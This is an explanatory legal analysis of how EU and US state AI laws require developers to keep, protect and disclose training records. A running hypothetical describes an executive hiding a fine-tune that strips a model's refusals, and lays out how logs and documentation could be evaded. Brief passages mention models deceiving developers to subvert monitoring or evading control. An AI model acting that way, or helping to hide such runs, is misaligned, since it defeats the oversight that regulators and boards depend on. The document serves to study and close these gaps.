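# Legal duties on AI developers to keep and disclose training records

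## Training records and the legal duties attached to them

A training record is any lasting trace of how a developer made or changed an AI model. A training run is a job, or a linked series of jobs, that changes the model's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Some runs, called pre-training, last for weeks and produce a model from scratch. Others, called fine-tunes, are shorter and change how an existing model behaves. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a proposal for recording training automatically, points out that a finished model rarely shows where, how or on what data its developer trained it. Outsiders who want to know what a company did to a model therefore depend mostly on the company's own records.

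For a long time, the law barely covered those records. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called for audit trails in AI development and noted that other fields had clear standards for retaining information, while AI mostly did not. Since then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to document some information, keep some of it and disclose some of it to a regulator or the public. It is unclear whether these laws make a developer's internal logs harder to falsify or switch off, especially when the company's leaders want to hide a training run.

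### What a training run leaves behind

The Allen Institute for AI published an unusually full record of how it trained Olmo 3, a family of language models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, the code that processed it, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. Their larger model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training took some 9.5 days on half the cluster and 35 more on all of it, including crashes and restarts. The team then did two parallel runs and merged the results, and ran later stages several times with different settings. Training a model therefore involves many separate jobs, many of which contribute nothing to the version that the public sees.

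A single run at a large developer will typically leave:

- entries in the job scheduler, the software that hands out chips, showing which account started the job, when, and on how many chips
- configuration files with the settings and the version of the code
- a data manifest, which lists the datasets and their versions
- checkpoints
- entries showing which accounts read or copied the weights
- evaluation results

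Training records, and what people later make of them, can be sorted into four layers. The lowest is the automatic log, which software writes during the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small library that does this for fine-tuning. It records settings and results, writing an entry when the run starts, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation and whenever the software saves a checkpoint. An engineer attaches the library by adding one argument to the training script, and can easily leave it out.

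The next type of record is the working record, which consists of the tickets, emails, notes and approvals that staff produce as they work. A reader would learn from it who authorised a training run and why. Ojewale and colleagues observe that this material is often scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads, and that the technical tools frequently omit who approved a change. They propose recording approvals and waivers in the same log as the automated entries.

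Compiled documentation is an account assembled from those two layers for readers outside the team, such as the technical documentation that EU law requires. The public summary is shorter still and open to anyone. Examples include the model card, which is a brief published description of a model, and the transparency reports that the US state laws require. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents static because people often compile them by hand to describe a model at one moment, usually its release.

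Each higher layer of records has less detail and depends more on what people choose to include. A fine-tune left out of the documentation may still appear in the scheduler's log, but a regulator who reads only the documentation will not know to ask about it. The EU's AI Act also separates these layers, at least for "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Recital 71, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for technical documentation and, separately, for automatic logs of events over the system's lifetime. These logs are for checking how the system operates and do not record the training of the underlying model.

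### Four duties, and the power to check

A law can ask four different things of a developer with respect to a record:

- to create it
- to keep it for a stated period (a retention duty)
- to keep it intact, or at least to make any alteration visible (an integrity rule)
- to disclose it, to a regulator, to business customers or to everyone

A statute can impose any one of these duties without the others, though people tend to treat them all as "record-keeping". So far, disclosure duties are the most common in AI law and integrity rules are the rarest.

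An integrity rule usually calls for a tamper-evident record, meaning one in which later changes can be detected. One common technique, used by Ojewale and colleagues, is the hash chain. Each entry carries a short digital fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and the links that follow no longer match, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate everything after the altered entry, unless a copy of a fingerprint is stored beyond their reach. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest anchoring the log to an outside time-stamping service. A hash chain also cannot reveal a training run that was never logged.

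The inspection power, which is separate from all four duties, is a regulator's legal power to demand records or to examine the model and the systems around it. It requires nothing of the developer until the regulator uses it. Without it, the regulator sees only what the developer chooses to hand over. But if the developer has no duty to create a record, a regulator that uses the power may find that no record exists, without any breach by the developer.

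A developer can meet its duty to disclose a record and still break its duty to keep it. California's law requires the biggest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a developer may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted information for five years. Suppose a company publishes on time and properly explains its redactions, but deletes the original two years later in a storage clean-up. It would then have broken the duty to keep the record, and anyone who asked in the third year what had been redacted would have to take the company's word.

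If an employee replaces the unredacted original with a rewritten version, the company has failed to retain the information, but an outsider would struggle to notice because the statute does not require tamper-evident storage. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own plan. It does not name losing the unredacted original, although a lawyer might argue that this falls under one of the listed violations.

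### The laws and their thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers to draw up technical documentation covering training and testing, keep it up to date in case the authorities request it, and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent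 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It has begun using these powers, sending a first round of information requests to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

In the United States, the states have legislated ahead of Congress. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three laws cover the "frontier developer", a person or company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They reserve the heavier duties for a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level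 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of thresholds materially identical. The laws do not cover companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Each state has its own administering body: California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

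The EU's compute figure is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes this as the threshold for general-purpose models, which is slightly imprecise. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" and adds further duties, but the basic documentation duty also applies below it (with an exemption for some open-source models). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. By that estimate, the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pre-training, used roughly 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the EU figure and a hundredth of the American one.

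The state laws count compute cumulatively, adding any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer to the original training run. A model fine-tuned with very little compute is therefore still a frontier model if the model it started from had already crossed the compute threshold.

The Act and the three state statutes bind the companies they cover. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and one that declines has the same underlying duties and must show the Commission some other adequate means of meeting them. The states require large developers to publish risk plans, called frontier AI frameworks, that address a set list of topics. A developer chooses much of the content itself, but California and New York can both penalise it for not complying with what it wrote. A company that promised tamper-evident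 training logs in its framework would therefore make that voluntary practice enforceable. Researchers have proposed technical schemes for better logging, but these have no legal force on their own.

### A hidden fine-tune

One example is used throughout. The chief executive of a large frontier developer, which sells its models in both Europe and the United States, has a small team fine-tune an existing frontier model so that it no longer refuses certain orders. The new version is for internal use only, and the executive wants to hide it from the board, the rest of the staff and every regulator.

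The example borrows from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought judges that insiders are the most significant threat to a developer's security measures, especially senior executives who hold the relevant permissions or can demand them. It also identifies fine-tuning as a particular gap. Any fine-tune could produce a model that departs from the company's published rules, and technical staff fine-tune models so often that an improper run would be one among many ordinary ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models, adds that a model used internally may have different safeguards from the released version and that some insiders may have privileged access to it.

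None of this is evidence that an executive has done such a thing. Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they were written, but the example requires only a model worth misusing and an executive with enough authority. Developers may also remove refusals for honest reasons, such as testing what a model could do without its safeguards, and the executive could use that as a cover story if a colleague noticed the job.

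The run would ordinarily leave a scheduler entry, a configuration file, a dataset, an entry for the account that read the original weights, and a new checkpoint. The team might switch the logging off beforehand or delete the entries afterwards. It might alter them, or leave them alone and describe the run as routine research. The argument that legal duties would stand in the way has four premises:

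1. The duty covers this run.
2. The duty demands a record made at the time.
3. Someone outside the company can compare that record with something else.
4. The penalty reaches those who decide.

If all four conditions hold, hiding the training run means breaking the law in a way that others can discover and that has consequences for the people who ordered it.

Compute thresholds don't fully settle what a law covers, because a law may apply to a model but tie its duties to an event such as release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed duties before training began, whereas SB 53 concentrates on deployment. The timing matters because staff who write a document months after a training run can leave the run out without altering the logs.

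Training records need to be compared with other evidence because a forged log can be perfectly consistent with itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a demanding comparison. The developer stores a transcript of each run (data, settings and checkpoints), the chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights, and a verifier checks that the transcript would have produced the snapshot. Even this fails if the developer owns chips that the verifier does not know about. *AIBoMGen* instead has a neutral platform capture the data during training, so that nobody relies on the developer's account. Cruder comparisons, with a cloud provider's bills or an employee's testimony, may also catch a lie.

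California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. The company pays the penalty, and its chief executive may consider it a modest expense.

A law might do some good even if one of the argument's premises doesn't hold. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks that many potential abusers are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose. Even a weak duty could be enough to stop an opportunist if it forced one more employee to sign a false statement. The executive in the example has already decided to act, so the example is a harder test than most real cases would be, but it is also the case in which a reliable record would matter most.

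## What the EU requires developers to write down and keep

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires technical documentation that covers the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Neither provision requires the provider to keep a log. A log would make several of the items in the annex easier to fill in, but staff could write all of them after training has finished.

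Article 53 also sets no retention period for the documentation of general-purpose models, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows. By contrast, Article 18, which DATUREX's *Art. 18 AI Act* reproduces, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. Since providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation on request, they presumably must keep some version of it for as long as the model is on sale. But Article 53 does not require them to save the old version when they update it. The voluntary Code of Practice fills much of this gap for the companies that signed it.

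### What Annex XI covers

Section 1 of the annex applies to providers of general-purpose models, and Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, the annex requires the Section 1 information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room for argument about how much detail providers must give. Some items, such as the licence and the acceptable use policy, have little to do with training.

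For the items that concern training, the best guide to the expected level of detail is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, an optional template that comes with the Code. The form gathers the Section 1 items into one document, recommends word counts for the descriptions and specifies a precision for the numbers. The figures in the table are those the AI Office would receive.

| Annex XI item | What the form accepts | Log or later description? |
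|---|---|---|
| Design choices and their rationale | About 100 words on the model's design and 200 on why the developer made its main training choices | Description |
| Training methods | About 400 words on the main stages | Description |
| Data provenance | Tick-boxes for types of source, and about 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected the data | Description |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, to two significant figures | A number that a data manifest would supply |
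| Compute | Measured or estimated operations, to two significant figures, with the method used | A number, but an estimate is enough |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | A number that a scheduler log would supply |
| Energy | Measured or estimated megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, or "N/A" if a supplier withholds the necessary information | A number, but an estimate is enough |
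| Evaluations (systemic risk only) | Not in the form; the annex requires a detailed description, with results, criteria and metrics | Description, plus results that date from the test |
| Adversarial testing and fine-tuning (systemic risk only) | Not in the form; the annex requires a detailed description of the measures in place | Description |

Compute, training time and energy look most like log data. An engineer could work out the compute fairly closely from a scheduler's log, but staff could also get an acceptable figure without one, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The annex then allows them to derive the energy figure from the compute figure if they don't know the true consumption. The figures could therefore agree without coming from any record of what the chips did. Article 53 empowers the Commission to set a common method of measurement, but until it does,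 each provider describes its own.

Rounding also obscures a large amount of compute. A reported total of 2.4 × 10^25 operations could mean anything from 2.35 to 2.45 × 10^25, a range of about 10^24 operations. That is roughly what the larger Olmo 3 model needed for its initial pre-training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, or one part in 400,000 of the reported total. National authorities see even less detail, since the form gives them only the order of magnitude for compute and a broad range for training time, such as one to three months.

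The duty to report evaluation results comes closest to requiring a record made at the time, because a provider that kept no results cannot honestly report a score. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also commits signatories with systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a Model Report justifying their view that the model's risks are acceptable. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These records cover testing, though, and reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

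Section 2 names fine-tuning alongside adversarial testing and requires the provider to describe, where applicable, "the measures put in place" for such work. This could mean an account of each significant fine-tune or, at least as plausibly, a general account of the company's practice, which would not list individual runs.

The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, "in light of evolving technological developments", so it might be able to add a logging item without a new statute. But delegated acts may change only the non-essential parts of an EU law, and providers would probably argue that a duty to keep training logs goes beyond that.

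### The public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a separate "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The exemption for open-source models does not cover this duty. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* describes a simple document that lists the main data collections, such as large public or private databases, and explains the other sources in narrative form. The summary is mainly for people with an interest in the data, especially copyright holders. A provider can comply without disclosing how many training runs it did or who ordered them.

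Because the summary is published, anyone can save a copy when it appears and easily spot any unannounced changes made later. The technical documentation stays with the provider until an authority requests it, so outsiders have no earlier copy to compare it with.

More than 30 of the companies that received the AI Office's first information requests, on 29 August 2026, had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Older models have extra time, so a missing summary is not necessarily a breach. A request does not in itself establish a violation, and in October the Commission was still reviewing replies to its August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

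### Who has signed the Code, and what signing does

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list.

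The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories therefore have less paperwork and more legal certainty. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a company following the Code has breached the Act. Article 53 allows providers to rely on codes of practice only until a harmonised European standard is available.

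xAI and Meta have not signed the transparency chapter, which commits developers to keep old versions of the model documentation for ten years and to protect the documentation's integrity. They might keep equally good records anyway, and the Commission might insist that they do, but it would have to base that demand on Article 53, which doesn't mention keeping old versions or protecting integrity.

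### How long the documents must last

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must complete the model documentation by the time it places the model on the market. It must then update the documentation as the model changes and keep previous versions until ten years after the model's release. This is a clear improvement on Article 53, since a regulator could compare what a company wrote in 2026 with what it wrote in 2029. However, because the documentation is not due until release, the Code allows staff to write all of it months after the training runs it describes. And because the ten years run from the model's release, a company that releases a model in 2026 and revises its documentation in 2035 has to keep the replaced version for only about a year.

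All versions of the documentation stay with the company. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to give the AI Office information on request, "in its most up-to-date form". The AI Office can also request additional information it needs for its work, which presumably includes an older version, but its staff would first have to suspect that the older version differed from the current one.

Measure 10.1, in the safety chapter, covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after it is placed on the market. They must also "keep track of" their risk management processes and key decisions, and their reasons for choosing particular methods. They need not keep this second set of records in one place and may compile it when the AI Office requests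 it.

This concession is sensible for an honest company, because such material is scattered widely across tickets and emails. But the AI Office may then read an account written after its request arrived, by people who know what it is looking for. The original tickets and emails, if they survived, would limit how far that account could depart from what happened. It is unclear whether companies must keep them for ten years. The sentence setting that period comes after the list of detailed descriptions and before the duty to keep track of decisions, and nothing in the measure expressly connects it to that duty.

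Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the relevant information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later. This includes the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. According to a recital in the same chapter, companies should prepare in advance because the information behind an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of it. The same reasoning would justify automatic training logs, but the chapter applies it to incident tracking and lets the company decide what to track.

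### "Unintended alterations"

Measure 1.3 is the closest the Code's transparency chapter comes to an integrity rule. Signatories promise that the documented information will be "controlled for quality and integrity", retained as evidence of compliance with the Act, and "protected from unintended alterations". The Code encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any.

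On a narrow reading, the last of those promises covers accidents, such as a corrupted file or an edit saved over the wrong version. It would also cover an edit by an intruder or a disgruntled employee, since the company did not intend it. It would not cover an edit that the chief executive orders, because for most legal purposes a company's intentions are those of the people who run it. The word "unauthorised" would have left much the same gap, because a chief executive can usually authorise such an edit.

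The wider reading relies on the rest of the sentence. If someone has doctored a document, the company has not controlled it for integrity in any ordinary sense, and the document is poor evidence of compliance. On this reading, the words about alterations add a specific precaution to a general duty without narrowing it. The word "unintended" also need not imply that falsification is acceptable. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to alter the documentation whenever relevant facts change, so the drafters needed a word to distinguish mishaps from routine updates. A promise to protect the documentation from every alteration would have contradicted that requirement.

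The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives an example of how to interpret this kind of text. It covers a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The paper considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read to have practical effect.

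The same method gives a fairly good case for the wider reading of Measure 1.3. The ordinary meaning of "unintended" supports the narrow reading, but the ordinary meaning of "integrity" does not, and "integrity" appears without qualification in both the measure's title and the commitment above it. One of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess compliance, which false documentation would defeat. A recital in the safety chapter calls for purposive interpretation, but it applies only to that chapter, so a lawyer arguing about Measure 1.3 would have to rely on general principles of EU law. Proportionality weighs somewhat against the wider reading, at least if that reading would add expensive storage requirements to a sentence that mentions none.

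If the wider reading is right, deliberate falsification would be a departure from the Code, but it would be no easier to detect. A signatory can comply without a hash chain, an outside time stamp or a copy beyond its own control. The measure also protects "the documented information", which most naturally means the compiled account, not the underlying training logs. An account that was false from the start has not been altered, so only the words about quality and integrity could cover it.

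The dispute over the meaning of "unintended" hardly matters for one common kind of tampering. If an employee overwrites a paragraph in last year's documentation, the company breaks its promise under Measure 1.1 to keep the previous version. The form has fields for a version number and the date of the last update, but anyone able to rewrite the paragraph could probably change those too.

### A sample framework

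Signatories of the safety chapter must also adopt a framework that sets out how they manage systemic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a sample for developers to adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on California's SB 53. METR does not claim that the sample is enough to reduce risk to an acceptable level, so it is better evidence of how an informed reader understands the rules than of best practice.

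METR's record-keeping clause closely follows Measure 10.1. The imaginary developer promises to write and update the four detailed descriptions throughout the model's lifecycle and to keep them for at least ten years after placing it on the market. Key decisions and their justifications appear in a separate list of things that the developer "will track but may not have prepared documentation ready for", which the ten-year promise does not cover. METR thus seems to have chosen the less demanding reading of Measure 10.1, which is ambiguous on this point. The clause does not mention scheduler logs, checkpoints or protection against alteration.

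Other parts of the draft would be hard to carry out without logs. METR lists questions that the people responsible for risk should be able to answer, including how hard it would be for a few insiders to undermine monitoring, build secret loyalties into a model or divert a large fraction of the company's compute to their own training run. It also suggests reporting what share of compute goes to projects that are secret within the company, and how many staff can access the servers that store the weights. A developer would need scheduler and access records to answer these questions properly. Even then, a small fine-tune would use too little compute to show up in the answers about compute. The count of staff with access to the weights is more promising, because even a small fine-tune has to start from a copy of them.

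### When the duties apply

The duties in Article 53 began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) explains. Until then, a company's models can be under different rules depending on when it released them.

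The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat any further development of a model by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, not as a new model. A company that fine-tuned a 2024 model in late 2026 might therefore also claim the extra time given to older models.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, does not appear to have changed Article 53. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and there are none marked in that article. Enforcement powers for general-purpose models also took effect on the planned date.

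### What the hidden fine-tune would leave on paper

Suppose the duties cover the executive's run, though this is open to dispute for a model that never leaves the company. Suppose also that the company has signed the whole Code and that its original model is too recent to get extra time to comply.

Further training of a private copy of a model would hardly change the Model Documentation Form, even if staff filled it in honestly. The form has a field for the names of the model's versions, but only the publicly available ones. The additional compute would be too small to change the rounded total, and the extra data would probably fall into a category the company had already ticked. A careful employee might add a sentence to the 400 words on training methods. The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. A company that distributes its weights might enter a digital fingerprint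 of them, while one that sells access through an online service can enter the service's address instead. Both entries concern the released model rather than the private copy.

The Model Report is a more serious obstacle. Samwald and colleagues require it to describe the versions that the company makes available "and/or" uses, including differences in their safety mitigations, and their definition of use includes the company's own. Their examples of safety mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, so the report should note when a version lacks those refusals. The company must also update the report if further training changes the model's behaviour enough to undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives its own copy, which may omit only what national security law requires, so the company cannot later rewrite what it reported.

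An executive who can delay internal approvals could still delay notifying the AI Office of a change that stays in-house. The company must send an update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and an update is confirmed once it has the required internal approvals. If the company were putting the changed model on the market, it would have to finish the update beforehand. For an in-house change, the Code says only that the update should be complete within a "reasonable amount of time", although at some point the delay would stop being reasonable.

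The company could also hide the run behind a legitimate "helpful-only" version, which has few or no refusals and is kept for testing. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than one already judged safe. A Model Report might therefore already mention a version without refusals, and a reader at the AI Office would have no reason to suspect a second one.

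Perhaps the simplest way to hide the run is to tell nobody. The compliance staff who compile these documents rely on what the technical teams tell them, and the executive's small team would leave the run out. The compliance staff would then sign an account they believed was accurate, and the company could store that incomplete account for the full ten years. No one would have altered a document, so the argument over "unintended" would never arise. If the hidden model later contributed to a serious incident, the company would have to investigate the cause and keep its findings for five years, but the executive might well control that investigation too. The scheduler entry for the job and the entry for the account that copied the weights would contradict the documents, but the documentation duties do not expressly require the company to keep either entry.

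## What California and New York require developers to publish and keep

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to write an account of how it trained a model. Both laws address catastrophic risk, and the documents they require describe how a company assesses and manages it. Those documents need not include even the number of training runs. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The final version of the RAISE Act takes effect a year later and copies much of California's text almost word for word.

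### The documents SB 53 calls for

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten topics for the framework, most of which concern dangerous capabilities and how the company responds to them. The topics closest to training records are security for unreleased weights, risks from the company's own use of its models, and internal governance to ensure staff follow the framework.

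SB 53 narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

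Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to cover training data, compute or methods. A substantially modified version of an older model also needs a report, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial.

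Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses and communicates in writing. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter seems to have nothing to send, although it would violate its framework if the framework promised an assessment.

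Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to attach logs. Outsiders can't use these filings to check a company's public account, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual report that the office must produce from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

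SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

A compliance officer who repeats what the technical team told her would probably meet both conditions, if she had no reason to doubt it. The company's attempt to rely on her good faith looks weak if its chief executive knew the truth, because courts often attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company. A company that never mentions a training run is in a better position, because the Attorney General would have to show that the omission made something else the company said misleading.

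### The five-year retention rule

SB 53's only express retention duty is to keep information redacted from published documents for five years. This does not cover the confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services, which are not published, or information that a developer leaves out of a published document instead of redacting. For example, if a developer condenses a 300-page risk assessment into two pages for its transparency report and then redacts one sentence, it must keep that sentence for five years. SB 53 would not prohibit it from immediately deleting the full assessment and the logs of the tests behind it.

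Section 22757.15 does not list losing redacted information among the acts it penalises. Only the Attorney General can sue under that section, and might argue that a redacted document stops being compliant once the original is gone, so the company has failed to publish a "compliant" document. But a court might well disagree, because the document was compliant when the company published it.

The penalty section also applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has the same duties to retain redacted information, publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

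### How a framework could create a logging duty

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so it can create a logging duty for itself by committing to keep logs there. The most likely place for such a commitment is the required passage on how it secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". If the framework states that the company logs all access to unreleased weights and keeps the logs for three years, switching off the logging or deleting the logs after a year would be a violation. The Attorney General would not have to show that anyone suffered harm or that the training run was improper.

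How much this helps depends on the wording of the company's promise. If a company promises only "appropriate access controls", a missing log proves very little. A stronger promise would have software copy each access entry to a store that no single employee can alter, and would require two named officers to approve any change to the logging. Requiring two approvals would also help with the problem of authority, because a chief executive's order, which would normally count as authorisation, would not be enough on its own.

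SB 53 requires the framework to describe only how the company "approaches" each topic. Companies have a reason to stay vague, since each precise promise is one more they can break. New York's final text requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" the same topics. Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may lead to more specific commitments starting in January 2027.

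A developer might also commit to keeping logs indirectly, through a standard it adopts. Its framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, includes a control on producing and protecting logs. A developer that commits to this standard in its framework may therefore have committed to producing and protecting logs, unless it excludes the training cluster from that commitment.

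The company can also withdraw a promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. An executive might try to drop the logging clause on 1 March, order the fine-tune without logs on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The Attorney General would presumably reply that on 2 March the company still had to follow the framework on its website, which promised logs. That seems the better reading, because the statute treats writing, following and publishing the framework as parts of one duty. Even if the executive's reading prevailed, the public would see that the company had removed the promise and would see its stated reason.

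A dispute from February 2026 shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception and the sabotage of safety research. The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy.

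The Midas Project cannot enforce SB 53, and its allegation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. The dispute was about safeguards, not logs, but a company could defend a vague logging promise in the same way, by explaining what it had meant once someone might hold it to the promise. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, which might help the Attorney General challenge a convenient interpretation.

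### The hidden fine-tune under SB 53

The executive's private copy counts as a frontier model, but it does not need a transparency report because the executive intends to keep it inside the company. The report is required only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party.

The duties on internal use are more relevant. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, and how it manages the risks of internal use in general. If the company commits in its framework to assessing every new version, the executive would have to either commission an assessment, which would mean more people learning about the run, or skip it and violate the framework. If the company commits to an assessment only before extensive use, a small team's private copy might not need one.

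A model that carries out an executive's unlawful orders is acting under human direction and has not evaded its user's control. Unless the orders concern weapons of the listed kinds, the company could therefore argue that the private copy poses no catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The Attorney General could answer that a model given one broad order and left to work for days has no meaningful human oversight, or that training away some refusals may also weaken the refusals about weapons. Both answers seem reasonable, but the Attorney General would need evidence of what the model could do and how the team used it.

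The run is almost certainly not a reportable incident. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a colleague discovered the private copy the next morning, before anyone had used it, the company would have nothing to report. The executive would also say that the modification was authorised. Another type of incident involves a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, but this does not cover staff who do the same thing. (SB 53's separate whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which adds damage to property.)

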